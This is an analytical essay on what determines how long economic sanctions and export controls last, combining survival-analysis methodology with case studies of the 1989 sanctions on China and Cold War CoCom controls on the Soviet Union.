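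Both results could be right if a change of leader moves the two hazards in opposite directions. Suppose that before an election the yearly chance of compliance is 8 per cent and the chance of capitulation is 4 per cent. After the election the target expects better terms and waits, so compliance falls to 4 per cent and capitulation rises to 8 per cent. The total stays at 12 per cent, so a model that lumps all endings together would show no effect, even though the election had doubled the risk of capitulation.

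The leadership result may also reflect how cases are counted. In 2003 the United States imposed sanctions on more than 35 countries that refused to grant Americans immunity from the International Criminal Court. Barack Obama lifted sanctions of this kind on 44 countries within months of taking office in 2009. A dataset with one case per target would record dozens of capitulations after a change of leader, although one president had changed one policy. Forty-four cases would be more than a quarter of the American total in Attia and Grauvogel's 2019 data. The leadership result should be retested without these cases before anyone uses it to predict the fate of an export control.

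The finding on alignment agrees with Drezner's argument that senders hold out longer against countries with which they expect future conflict. It also means that an average rate of capitulation across sanctions on friends and enemies probably overstates the risk that a sender will give in on a restriction aimed at a rival.

Bolks and Al-Sowayel (2000), in *How Long Do Economic Sanctions Last?*, found that sanctions tend to last longer against governments with centralised political authority, according to Grauvogel and Attia's review of the field. This is probably because such governments can protect themselves from the costs and so have less need to concede. The target's form of government should matter less for a restriction meant only to deny a technology.

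Morgan and Krustev tested their claim about timing on the TIES data, whose original version contains 888 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions between 1971 and 2000. The results supported their claim that bargaining has less influence as a dispute goes on and domestic political realignment has more. A single hazard ratio for the whole life of a sanction would have averaged out these changes. However, the data leave out some important long-running sanctions that began before 1971, in which domestic politics had the most time to have an effect.

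The effect of age is easy to misread, because the share of surviving restrictions that end each year can fall even if no single restriction becomes more durable. Suppose half of all restrictions have a 20 per cent chance of ending each year and the other half have a 3 per cent chance. In the first year, 11.5 per cent of them end. By the sixth year, most of the weaker ones have ended, and the rate among the survivors is below 8 per cent. By the eleventh, it is about 5 per cent. A government therefore cannot assume that a weak restriction will become safe if it survives the first few years.

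### Expiry dates, monitoring and the number of senders

Evidence is mixed on whether sanctions end sooner when they include review provisions or a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a fixed date unless the sender renews it. Attia and Grauvogel (2019) found expiry dates in only 5 per cent of US decisions and review provisions in around 10 per cent of cases, and American sanctions have the longest average duration. But most UN sanctions include both review provisions and clear conditions for relief, and they still last longer on average than the EU's. UN sanctions mostly concern armed conflicts, which may take longer to resolve. Comparing four senders cannot separate the effect of the clauses from the effect of the disputes.

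The IST dataset allows a closer comparison because its compilers coded the design of each sanction from official documents instead of press reports. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel 2023) found that clearly stated conditions for ending a sanction reduced its expected duration. Sanctions lasted significantly longer when the sender invested in monitoring or changed its goals during the sanction.

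Setting up a body to monitor a sanction may make it last longer, because senders can become reluctant to abandon something they have invested in. But senders also have more reason to fund monitoring when they already intend to keep a sanction for years, so the monitoring may not be what makes it last. The effect of clear conditions is uncertain for a similar reason, since they are easier to write for a modest demand, such as holding an election, than for a large one. The link between changed goals and longer sanctions may be partly mechanical, because a sanction in force for 15 years has had more time to acquire new goals than one that ended after a year. Researchers can correct for this by counting a change of goals only from the year it happened.

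Export controls meant to deny a technology often set no condition that the target could meet to have them lifted. If the association between clear conditions and shorter sanctions is causal, these controls should formally stay in force longer than ordinary sanctions.

There is less evidence on how the number of senders affects duration. More than 50 of the 109 countries in the 2019 data faced several senders at once, and the senders lifted their sanctions in the same year in less than a third of these cases. Average duration does not consistently rise or fall with the number of governments involved. Sanctions by regional organisations last five years on average, those by the UN seven, and those by the United States acting alone eight. Counting senders also does not distinguish an ally that makes the restricted good from one that only signs the declaration. If the only other country that makes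 a machine lifts its restriction, the target may be able to buy all it wants even while several other senders keep theirs.

### The sender's costs and the problem of selection

These studies offer firmer results about politics than about the commercial losses on which the lobbying explanation depends. This is partly because, in theory, the sender's losses could either shorten a sanction or prolong it. Grauvogel and Attia describe research on "sanctions fatigue", in which a sender becomes less willing to bear the losses over time, and on sunk costs, in which a sender keeps a sanction because lifting it would waste what it has already spent.

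Selection is a more serious difficulty. Governments choose which restrictions to impose, and they usually accept a very costly one only if they think the danger is grave. Suppose the true yearly hazards are as follows.

| | Minor danger | Grave danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap restriction | 10% | 5% |
| Costly restriction | 20% | 10% |

Suppose that, for a given danger, a high cost doubles the hazard that a restriction will end. Suppose also that governments impose cheap restrictions against minor dangers and costly ones against grave dangers, and that the hazard is 10 per cent in both groups. Researchers who compare the groups would wrongly conclude that cost makes no difference. This could mislead a government considering a costly restriction against a minor danger, for which the hazard would be 20 per cent. A statistical model can adjust for the gravity of the danger only if somebody has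 measured how grave it seemed to the sender at the time.

The data may omit exporters' most complete successes. If a government drops a planned restriction after hearing from industry, there is no sanction whose duration can be measured. TIES includes threats that governments did not carry out, but the Global Sanctions Data Base does not record threats. Neither dataset would include a draft rule that officials quietly abandoned.

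Selection also complicates comparisons between democracies and autocracies. Lektzian and Souva (2003), in *The economic peace between democracies*, argue that democracies impose sanctions more often because they contain a greater variety of interest groups. If so, democracies probably adopt some sanctions that autocracies would not, and a difference in average duration could reflect which sanctions governments choose as much as how firmly they maintain them.

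### Formal endings and actual trade

All of these results depend on when a sanction ends, which is often hard to determine. Senders removed sanctions gradually in more than 43 per cent of the cases in Attia and Grauvogel's 2019 study. The EU began taking people and companies off its Zimbabwe blacklist in 2010, suspended its restrictions on aid in 2012, and in 2013 suspended nearly everything except the measures against President Robert Mugabe and his wife. A researcher could defend any of those years as the end, or say that the sanctions had not ended. The EU also reimposed sanctions on Fiji and Togo on the same grounds as before, and researchers could count each country as one long case or two short ones.

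Other sanctions remain in force but do very little. The EU's arms embargo on China has no review or sunset clause. Attia and Grauvogel, drawing on earlier research, say it has practically no effect on EU arms sales to China. In a survival analysis, it counts as one of the most durable sanctions in the data.

Export restrictions are especially prone to this error because officials can relax them through licences. The error does not average out across cases, because exporters who can get licences have little reason to fight for repeal, so the restrictions that officials have loosened most may stay in law the longest. Lobbying could then appear to have no effect, or even to prolong restrictions, in the cases where it was most effective.

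A survival analysis based on legal dates would put all the countries sanctioning Russia in the same category, as having sanctions in force, but the effects of their sanctions on trade differed. Yalcin and colleagues estimated these effects for 2022 and 2023 with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries fell by about 24 per cent relative to its trade with countries that imposed no sanctions. American and Canadian sanctions had the largest effects, and British and Japanese ones the smallest. Although EU members apply common sanctions, the effects were large for Sweden, the Czech Republic and Poland and small for Malta, Estonia and Latvia. Meanwhile, Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than ordinary diversion of trade would explain.

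These figures are a poor measure of how effectively sanctions kept goods from Russia. They cover all trade, including goods that were never sanctioned, and the differences between countries may reflect what each used to sell to Russia as well as how strictly it enforced the rules. Yalcin and colleagues caution that the war may have made the trade data less reliable.

Very little of this evidence concerns technology. The Global Sanctions Data Base sorts sanctions into trade, financial, travel, arms, military assistance and other measures, and divides trade sanctions only into complete or partial bans on imports or exports. A control on advanced machine tools, if it counted as a sanction at all, would therefore be in the same class as a ban on luxury goods. The type of measure may well affect how long it lasts. Jeong (2019), in *Do sanction types affect the duration of economic sanctions?*,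 argues that cutting off foreign aid makes targets give in sooner because the loss falls heavily on elites and the regime's main supporters. Withholding machine tools or chips is less likely to have that effect, and a government that does so may not be seeking a concession. IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, distinguishes sanctions that coerce a target from those that constrain what it can do, and judges that constraining sanctions have a better, though less visible, record. A constraining measure can work for years without changing the target's policy, and those years would be recorded as failure in databases that define success as winning concessions.

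## A comparison within one episode: the 1989 sanctions on China

Databases of sanctions cover disputes as different as coups, wars and nuclear programmes, so researchers can rarely tell whether a costly sanction ended early because of its cost or because of the dispute behind it. The 1989 sanctions on China allow a narrower comparison because they had the same cause and the same target, and every sender could see what China did afterwards to earn relief. Within about six weeks of the killings in Beijing on 3 and 4 June, the United States, Japan, the European Community and the World Bank had all cut back their dealings with China. Some of these measures ended within a year and a half, while others are still in force.

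If commercial losses erode sanctions, the measures that cost the senders' firms most should have ended first. But the measures also differed in who could lift them and how dangerous the withheld goods were, which could also explain how long they lasted. Several senders imposed two or more measures under the same rules, and comparing those measures helps separate the explanations.

### How a yen loan worked

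Japanese firms had the most at stake in a package of cheap government loans. In August 1988 Prime Minister Noboru Takeshita promised China 810 billion yen, then worth $5 billion to $6 billion, in the third such package since 1979. Japanese officials described it in 1989 as a six-year programme for 1990 to 1995, although newspapers and British diplomats usually gave its dates as 1990 to 1994.

The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *円借款の供与に関する日本国政府と中華人民共和国政府との間の交換公文* (1990), an exchange of notes between the two governments, sets out the terms of the yen loans. The Overseas Economic Cooperation Fund, a Japanese state lender, lent yen to the Chinese government for projects that both sides had agreed on. China paid 2.5 per cent interest, repaid no principal for ten years and then had 20 years to repay it. The Chinese agency in charge of a project normally held an international tender, and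 the loan paid the winning supplier.

Such a loan is partly a gift. If China would otherwise have borrowed at 7 per cent, its yearly repayments on each 100 yen lent were worth about 53 yen on the day of the loan, so Japan gave away the other 47. Freezing the loans therefore saved Japanese taxpayers money, but Japanese exporters lost orders.

The notes cover 42.6 billion yen for five projects: a port near Shenzhen, roads and telephones on Hainan island, a railway, air traffic control, and a telephone network for nine provinces and cities, which took more than 40 per cent of the money. They do not name the suppliers. Makers of telephone exchanges such as NEC and Fujitsu were natural bidders, as were construction companies and the trading houses that arranged large export deals. Foreign companies could compete too, because Japan had "untied" the loans, so China did not have to spend them on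 Japanese goods. China did give Japanese contractors one advantage in writing, by agreeing not to charge them duty on construction equipment they brought in.

### From freeze to resumption

The Japan Times (2020) reported from newly declassified records that Japan's government decided on 4 June 1989, the day of the killings, to oppose sanctions by the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. The government feared that sanctions would isolate China and damage Japan's relations with Beijing. At first it also opposed a joint G7 statement of condemnation.

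Eight days later the China Division of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out its approach in *Our Country’s Future China Policy (Taking the Situation into Account)* (1989). Its officials called the shootings unacceptable on humanitarian grounds, but they wanted to minimize the effect on relations with China and keep the coming summit from "ganging up on China".

In the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Document for the Vice Minister* (1989), dated 21 June, the aid officials proposed to continue projects already under way and delay new ones, including the 810 billion yen package. Takeshita had promised the package, but the governments had signed nothing, so Japan could delay it by not sending a survey team. The officials told colleagues to avoid the words "freeze", "cancellation" and "fundamental revision".

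Japan joined the G7's condemnation at the Paris summit in July. The measures included suspending ministerial visits and arms sales and postponing new World Bank loans. Japan had obtained some softer language, and the leaders said they hoped China would create conditions that would allow it to avoid isolation.

The aid freeze had gaps even before Japan announced any relief. *Government Stooge or Public Advocate?*, a study of Japanese media coverage, states that Japan froze all new aid projects in 1989. But on 9 March 1990 the two governments signed a new grant to help China grow more food, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *食糧増産援助に関する日本国政府と中華人民共和国政府との間の交換公文* (1990). The grant was for up to 500 million yen, a tiny sum compared with the loans.

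In the weeks before the next summit, in Houston in July 1990, Japan told its partners that it intended to proceed with the loans. A diplomat told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu would oppose any summit statement that repeated the previous year's censure. At Houston, Kaifu announced that Japan would release the money in stages. President George H. W. Bush withheld his support but indicated he would not block the loans, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bush's China Policy Gets Japanese Nudge*. Japanese officials afterwards told British diplomats that the summit's wording gave them cover to proceed, but that they didn't want China to think lending was now unrestricted.

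The Los Angeles Times' *Japan to Extend $975-Million Loan* (1991), citing China's state news agency, reported that Japan formally lifted the freeze in November 1990 and soon afterwards extended $902 million. In August 1991 Kaifu became the first G7 leader to visit Beijing since the killings, and he confirmed another 129.6 billion yen for 22 projects. According to the Wilson Center's *Kaifu Toshiki’s August 1991 Visit to China*, the trip also resulted in China's announcement that it would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an agreement between the two governments that the Japanese emperor would visit China the next year.

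The freeze officially lasted about 17 months, but it delayed the 30-year loan by only about seven, because lending was not due to start until the fiscal year beginning in April 1990. Spread evenly over six years, the 810 billion yen package would have come to 135 billion a year. Japan committed roughly 120 billion in the first fiscal year and 129.6 billion in the second, so by March 1992 it had promised China more than 90 per cent of what an even schedule would have provided.

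### Why Japan resumed lending

By May 1990, Japanese bankers and exporters were urging their government to release its frozen loans to China because Chinese purchases of Japanese goods had fallen sharply, according to *World Bank to Discuss New China Loans* (1990), a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times. Japan's banks had lent more to China than any other country's banks, and they were waiting for the government to lend before making new loans themselves. The freeze was only one reason sales had fallen, since China was also restricting imports under an austerity programme.

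Furuoka argues in *Japan’s foreign Aid Sanctions Policy Toward China* that Japan cut aid only because other donors criticised China so strongly, and that it resumed aid as soon as it found a suitable pretext. The files support this account of Japan's behaviour. But Furuoka assumes that economic interest drove Japanese aid policy, and the sequence of events alone cannot establish the motive.

The declassified files make lobbying look less important. The Japanese government took its position on the first day, before any exporter had lost an order to the freeze. In their June papers, officials treated eager companies mainly as an embarrassment. Aid officials did not want Japan to look like "a country that acts only according to economic interests", and warned that Japanese bids for new Chinese contracts would need particular care. *The Situation in China* (1989), the Japanese Ministry of Foreign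 Affairs' talking points for a meeting with the American secretary of state, records that the foreign minister had publicly asked companies to show restraint about sending staff back to China.

The officials' own reasons concerned China's stability. Nakajima (1989), Japan's ambassador in Beijing, argued in a secret cable, *Japan-China Relations (Opinion Statement)*, that outside pressure would not change the Chinese leaders' minds, might make them more rigid and could push them towards the Soviet Union. The archive dates the cable to September, but Nakajima probably wrote it in June, because he refers to Sosuke Uno as prime minister and Uno left office in August.

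These reasons were partly connected to trade. A decade of loans and exports had led Japanese officials to see China's modernisation as in Japan's interest, and companies did not need to lobby for this view because the ministry already held it. Some pages are also missing from the files, and a China Division memorandum would be unlikely to record a politician's conversation with a steel company.

Qian Qichen, China's foreign minister at the time, later wrote in his memoir that Japan had acted in its own interests. He called Japan "the weakest link in Western sanctions against China" and the best place to break through them. Kwok quotes the passage in *How Japan became the first nation to end China's isolation*. The memoir is good evidence that China deliberately sought to influence Japan, but weaker evidence about Japanese motives, because Qian saw them from outside and had reason to present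 the outcome as a success for Chinese diplomacy.

Japan's reluctance and its companies' complaints lasted throughout the freeze, so they cannot explain why it ended when it did. The American position did change. One Japanese banker told Reuters that relations with Washington mattered more to Japan than relations with China: "We can't afford to offend the U.S." In May 1990 Michio Watanabe, a senior politician in Japan's ruling party, went to Washington to ask Bush to lift the sanctions. In the same weeks Bush renewed China's normal trading terms and the World Bank approved a large loan. In late June China let the dissident Fang Lizhi, who had sheltered in the American embassy for a year, leave the country. Kaifu made his announcement about two weeks later.

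Bush himself had been looking for a way to restore normal relations. In early July 1989, days after he had suspended high-level exchanges, his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, flew secretly to Beijing. Japan's reluctance was already a month old, so the trip cannot have caused it. But when the press revealed the trip that December, it became harder for anyone in Washington to insist that Tokyo keep its distance from Beijing. Bush was also under pressure from Congress, which opposed new lending, so an ally's decision to lend gave him some of what he wanted at little political risk.

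The evidence suggests that Japan would have resumed the loans around the middle of 1990 even if its exporters had kept quiet. The exporters' losses may have led the government to act at Houston instead of a few months later. American disapproval, which had more to do with security and access to the American market than with the loans, kept the freeze in place for a year.

Whether this counts as erosion depends on whose aims one judges it by. In June 1989 the aid officials listed what they would consider before starting new projects: whether China had lifted martial law, Japan had withdrawn its advice to evacuate, and China was still committed to economic reform and able to carry out aid projects, along with what other countries were doing. China had lifted martial law in Beijing and Lhasa by May 1990, and by the summer Japan could argue that the other conditions were largely met. Members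 of the US Congress had wanted political reform and the release of prisoners. By their standard Japan had given up early, because China had freed nearly 800 people by its own account but its government had changed little.

### The smaller freeze of 1995

Japan suspended aid to China again in August 1995, this time on its own initiative, after China tested a nuclear weapon despite repeated Japanese requests to stop. Japan froze its grants, except for humanitarian and small local projects, but continued its much larger yen loans. It said that it would in principle keep the grants suspended until China had clearly stopped testing. Grants fell from 7.79 billion yen in the 1994 fiscal year to 480 million in 1995, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Official Development Assistance (ODA)*.

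Saori Katada's *Why Did Japan Suspend Foreign Aid to China?* (2001) looks to Japan's domestic politics to explain this decision. Politicians and a public strongly opposed to nuclear weapons wanted a firmer response, which would explain why Japan acted without American pressure. *Government Stooge or Public Advocate?* found that the Japanese media reacted very differently to the sanctions of 1989 and 1995.

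China carried out two more tests in the summer of 1996 and then declared a moratorium. Japan decided to resume grants in March 1997. The Japan Times' *Ikeda to inform China of resumed grant-in-aid* (1997) described the freeze as a "mainly symbolic protest". The first new grant bought medical equipment for women and children in Nanjing, and The Japan Times' *China falls to No. 2 spot on aid list* (1997) put its value at 1.7 billion yen.

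The grant freeze lasted about 19 months, two months longer than the loan freeze, although the loans were worth nearly 20 times as much a year. If duration depended simply on cost, the difference would be much bigger. However, Japan ended the grant freeze in 1997 after China had met its condition, while it ended the loan freeze in 1990 without having set a public condition that China could clearly meet. Sanctions with a clear condition tend to be shorter, as Attia and Grauvogel found in their wider data, so the grant freeze might have lasted longer without one.

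Money had little to do with China's decision to stop nuclear testing. China ended its tests shortly before signing the treaty that bans them, and 7 billion yen a year would hardly have changed the timetable of a nuclear weapons programme. Japan had also chosen a form of protest that left its exporters almost untouched, so they had little reason to campaign against it.

### The World Bank

The World Bank postponed $780 million of lending to China in 1989. The United States had asked international lenders to hold back new loans, and in Paris the rest of the G7 agreed. In early 1990 the G7 countries accepted an exception for "basic human needs", such as earthquake relief. On 29 May the Bank's directors approved $300 million for planting trees. The Christian Science Monitor noted that the project might fall outside the exception, but Bush supported it.

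Members of Congress tried to stop the limits on World Bank lending to China from being relaxed. Nancy Pelosi, then leading a congressional group on China, told the newspaper that two House committees had approved a plan to deduct the American share of any World Bank loan to China that did not serve basic needs. She also sent Bush a letter with 160 signatures. Leaders at the Houston summit relaxed the limits further anyway, and within two years the Bank was lending China more than it had before 1989.

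Exporters in the G7 countries lost some contracts, but the World Bank put its projects out to tender worldwide, so no single country's firms lost much. China bore most of the loss. The Bank's lending still recovered about as quickly as Japan's, so early relief did not require concentrated losses among exporters. Governments that wanted better relations with China could start improving them through the Bank, and Japan was watching the Bank's decisions for a signal. Japan released the larger share of its money after the Houston summit.

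### American arms, police equipment and reactors

Bush suspended arms sales to China on 5 June 1989. In February 1990 Congress wrote that ban into law, along with bans on police equipment, satellites for launch on Chinese rockets and nuclear cooperation. The president could lift any of them by reporting to Congress that China had made progress on political reform or that relief was in the national interest. The statute covered several kinds of exports on nearly the same terms, but the bans had very different outcomes.

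The arms ban is still in force. American arms sales to China had been small. The largest programme, worth roughly $500 million, was to fit new electronics to a Chinese fighter aircraft, and China cancelled it in 1990. In December 1992 Bush allowed the government to close out four suspended programmes and return Chinese property, which ended old contracts without reopening the trade. No president has since used the national interest clause to restart ordinary arms sales.

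The ban on police equipment has also survived, with occasional waivers. In 2002, President George W. Bush waived it to allow the sale of a bomb disposal unit to Shanghai's fire department. But the Commerce Department did not count ordinary video cameras and computers as police equipment, so American companies could still sell them for Chinese surveillance systems.

Nuclear cooperation had a large commercial lobby. China was planning many nuclear power stations, and American reactor makers, including Westinghouse, campaigned for access while French and Russian companies won orders. In January 1998 President Bill Clinton certified that China had met the requirements on nuclear exports to other countries, and an agreement pending since 1985 took effect that March. Satellite exports also had strong commercial backers, and presidents repeatedly waived the ban on them.

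Under this statute, the goods with large civilian markets got relief and the others did not. This fits the lobbying explanation, but officials might have ranked the goods in the same order without any lobbying. China had made promises about nuclear exports before Clinton acted, and a power reactor under inspection poses less of a military danger than a fighter's radar.

### The European arms embargo

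The European Community's leaders announced their measures in Madrid on 27 June 1989. They stopped military cooperation and arms sales, suspended high-level visits, and postponed new aid projects. All twelve governments had to agree before the Community could relax any of these measures.

Britain argued for restoring visits and cheap finance in 1990, while France and the Netherlands resisted. In October the twelve member states agreed to lift nearly all the sanctions except the military measures. Even Britain had not asked for an end to the ban on arms sales. The requirement for unanimity applied to all the measures, so it cannot by itself explain why the arms embargo lasted and the limits on visits did not.

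The embargo is a single clause in the leaders' political declaration, with no list of forbidden goods, and each country interprets it for itself. Britain decided in 1995 that it covered weapons, ammunition, warships, combat aircraft and equipment for internal repression, so items such as radar and engines could still be sold. In 2003 European Union members approved licences for about €416 million of military goods for China, roughly double the 2002 figure. China had been buying fighters and submarines from Russia since the early 1990s. European makers of components therefore had little to gain from formal repeal.

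The attempt to end the embargo began in late 2003, after China publicly asked for it to be lifted. President Jacques Chirac of France and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder of Germany argued that the embargo was out of date and insulted a country Europe wanted as a partner. France, which had resisted relaxation in 1990, now led the campaign. Both leaders were also promoting civilian exports such as Airbus aircraft and high-speed trains. In December 2004 the EU's leaders declared their political will to continue working towards lifting the embargo, and many diplomats expected a decision by the following June. A stricter code of conduct on arms exports was to replace it.

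The European Parliament voted heavily against lifting the embargo. The United States feared that European technology would help China in a war over Taiwan, and in February 2005 the House of Representatives condemned the plan by 411 votes to 3. Members of Congress threatened to limit access to American defence technology for European firms that sold arms to China. On 14 March China passed a law authorising force against Taiwan if it moved towards formal independence, which gave governments that already had doubts another reason to object. Britain, which had been ready to agree to lifting the embargo, withdrew its support. Schröder lost office that autumn, and his successor, Angela Merkel, opposed lifting the embargo.

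The American threat turned the usual commercial argument for repeal into an argument against it. Europe's largest arms makers did far more business with the United States than they could expect to do with China, so repeal could have cost them money. Because repeal also required unanimity, a few doubtful governments out of 25 were enough to keep the embargo in place.

### What separates the short-lived measures from the lasting ones

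The table includes the 1995 freeze for comparison.

| Measure | First relief | Status in December 2026 | Who bore the cost | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's freeze on new yen loans, 1989 | November 1990 | Ended | China, and Japanese exporters and banks | Japan's cabinet, wary of Washington |
| World Bank delay of new loans, 1989 | Early 1990, for basic needs | Ended | Mainly China | The Bank's directors, with the G7 countries holding many of the votes |
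| European limits on visits and new aid, 1989 | October 1990 | Ended | China, and some European exporters | All member governments |
| European arms embargo, 1989 | No formal relief | In force | European arms makers, which had sold China little | All member governments |
| US arms ban, 1989 | December 1992, to close old programmes | In force | A few American arms makers | The president, by waiver, or Congress |
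| US ban on police equipment, 1990 | Individual waivers, one of them in 2002 | In force | A few American manufacturers | The president, by waiver, or Congress |
| US ban on nuclear cooperation, 1990 | 1998 | Ended | American reactor makers | The president, by certification |
| Japan's freeze on grants, 1995 | March 1997 | Ended | Mainly China | Japan's cabinet |

The measures still in force all concern weapons or police equipment, while those that ended all concerned civilian business, aid or diplomacy. The lasting measures cost the senders' firms little, as the lobbying explanation predicts. They also covered the goods most closely connected to the killings and most useful in a future war, and a politician who proposed selling those goods again would have had to defend that in public. With only eight measures, and cost and danger closely linked in nearly all of them, no calculation can separate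 the effects of the two. The best test would be a costly ban on a dangerous good, which the episode did not produce, though the American satellite ban comes closest.

The rules for lifting a measure only partly explain how long it lasted. European governments needed unanimity to lift both the measure that ended in 1990 and the one that remains, and American presidents could waive the restrictions on both reactors and arms. The unanimity rule mattered most when governments were divided, as in 2005, when the European embargo might well have ended if a simple majority had been enough.

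The decisions also influenced one another, so they are not eight separate tests. Japan waited for the World Bank and the United States, and the Europeans relaxed their limits three months after Japan's announcement. The Far Eastern Department (1991), part of the British Foreign Office, credited Japan with taking the initiative in arguing for an end to the restrictions. If Japan had held out until 1992, several of the dates in the table might have been later. Drezner's account of allied cooperation would predict this kind of cascade, but governments all reacting to the same Chinese concessions would have produced much the same sequence.

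More basically, Japan's loans are an imperfect guide to export controls because the government was itself the lender and could enforce the freeze by not lending. An export control needs policing because goods can be smuggled through third countries. Ending the freeze also gave exporters customers with subsidised money to spend, from 30-year loans at 2.5 per cent, whereas ending an export ban only allows exporters to compete. They therefore had more reason to lobby for the loans than most exporters have to lobby against a ban of similar size.

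Delaying a loan also has different effects from delaying the sale of a machine. Japan could make up for the postponed loans within two years, and China later built the port and the telephone network. A country that cannot buy an advanced machine for two years may fall behind its rivals and be unable to catch up by buying the machine later. Japan kept lending until 2007, by which time China had become a major economic power. China is due to make its last repayment in 2047, according to *Forty-Two Years of Japanese ODA to China Comes to an End*.

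## Cold War case histories: CoCom, the grain embargo and the pipeline sanctions

Unlike Japan's freeze on loans, a ban on selling machines works only if every country that makes them stops its own firms from selling them. The United States and its allies tried to arrange this through CoCom for 44 years. In that period Washington also imposed two restrictions on the Soviet Union largely on its own, one on grain and one on equipment for a gas pipeline, and each lasted less than 16 months.

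### How CoCom worked

CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members and had 15 by 1953, including Canada, Japan and most of NATO. It rested on a "gentlemen's agreement" instead of a treaty, and European governments said little about it in public. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1979) noted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* that publicity might have forced some members to leave, because of opposition at home or conflicts with their own laws.

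The members kept three secret lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with possible military uses. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list, which had three grades. Members agreed not to sell top-grade goods to communist countries. They could sell limited quantities of second-grade goods, and could sell third-grade goods if they reported each sale and monitored how the buyer used them. An exporter could work out most of the secret industrial list by removing from the published American list the items that only the United States controlled.

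CoCom could not punish anyone. Its members set the rules unanimously, and each government licensed and policed its own firms. A firm that wanted to sell a forbidden item asked its government to request an exception, and delegates in Paris considered these requests every week. One objection was enough to deny a request, so the unanimity rule protected existing restrictions, but it also prevented the United States from adding new ones without its allies' consent. A government could still allow a sale by citing its national interest, but a State Department official counted only about 12 such cases in 30 years.

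American aid helped bring CoCom's members together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under a later law, countries that shipped embargoed goods could lose their aid, though Washington never cut off aid for this reason. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. CoCom lasted another 39 years, so aid cannot explain its survival.

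Officials in West Germany, France and Japan complained to the Office of Technology Assessment about CoCom but did not want to abolish it. CoCom's list of restricted goods gave Japan an excuse to refuse if China pressed it to sell ships or aircraft with military uses. West German and French officials thought companies helped to enforce the rules by watching their competitors for forbidden sales.

### China, détente and the growth of exceptions

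CoCom's embargo list grew to 285 items in January 1952, during the Korean War. It had fallen to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976.

During the Korean War, CoCom's members had also applied a stricter export control list to China than to the Soviet Union. In May 1957 Britain announced that it would sell China whatever it could sell the Soviet Union. This soon led other members to do the same, as Drezner's account of sanctions coalitions predicts. The coalition held, however, because its members still supported the Soviet list. The United States kept its own near-total embargo on China until 1971.

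During détente, the effort to reduce East-West tension in the 1970s, CoCom's export controls eroded mainly through exceptions. CoCom approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977, roughly a tenfold rise after inflation. In 1977 members made 1,087 requests and CoCom rejected 31. The United States objected to 30 of those. It also made the most requests, mainly because its firms led the world in computers.

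CoCom was stricter than its low rejection rate suggests. In 1976 it rejected only 3 per cent of requests, but it approved just $162 million worth, about 36 per cent of the value requested. Firms withdrew requests worth another $187 million. Some may have done so because they expected a refusal, and others because the deal had collapsed.

Some of the exceptions probably did military harm. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes how the Nixon administration let the American firm Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. The paper adds that as Washington asked for more exceptions, other CoCom members did too.

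### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, sold computer-controlled milling machines that ended up in a Leningrad shipyard. The Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg supplied the controls. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, but Toshiba Machine had told Japanese licensing officials that it was exporting a simpler model.

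Toshiba had turned the Soviet buyers down before. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment in breach of the rules. France later defended those sales by saying that the machines were only slightly above CoCom's limits and that détente had been in fashion. A firm that discovered a competitor's forbidden sale could report it or copy it, so commercial rivalry could undermine the rules as well as help to enforce them.

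The sales became public in 1987, after American analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had quieter propellers. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, so Lind and Mastanduno probably overstate the machines' effect when they write that the machines made the submarines impossible for NATO to track with its sensors.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and raised its penalties for illegal exports. A Japanese court fined the company and gave two of its employees suspended prison sentences. The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports of all Toshiba products for at least two years. Toshiba lobbied against the ban, and so did the American companies that bought its components, because they would have borne part of the cost. Their lobbying weakened the penalty, and the law that Congress passed in 1988 was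 much narrower. It banned imports of products from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barred the parent companies from federal contracts.

Congress also loosened other controls in 1988. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), that year's amendments barred the United States from keeping national security controls of its own on goods that buyers could get abroad. CoCom's members had known for years that enforcement was uneven. The National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls* reports that members used high-level meetings in the 1980s to call for national controls of "equal effectiveness" and to discuss their Paris office's lack of staff, space and equipment.

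### How much CoCom denied the Soviet Union

CoCom's long legal existence is weak evidence that it kept Western technology from the Soviet Union. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence operations had obtained about three-quarters of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Using documents from a Soviet defector, the US Defense Department calculated that such acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. However, the official who ran the department's export controls estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

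These officials had reasons to favour their own conclusions, since the man in charge of the controls wanted to show that they worked and those seeking stricter enforcement wanted to show that restricted technology was still getting through. Lind and Mastanduno, who collect these estimates, think Soviet central planning did more than CoCom to hold the country back. A factory manager who stopped production to install a new process might miss his quota, so even stolen technology spread slowly.

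### Why CoCom lasted, and whether chip controls can

Lind and Mastanduno argue that CoCom had three advantages over the present controls on chips for China. CoCom's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, whereas the countries that supply chip technology disagree about how dangerous China is. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom also met regularly, and its decisions applied to all members at once. Washington now negotiates with one government at a time, and Chinese firms have bought up equipment in the gaps between announcements.

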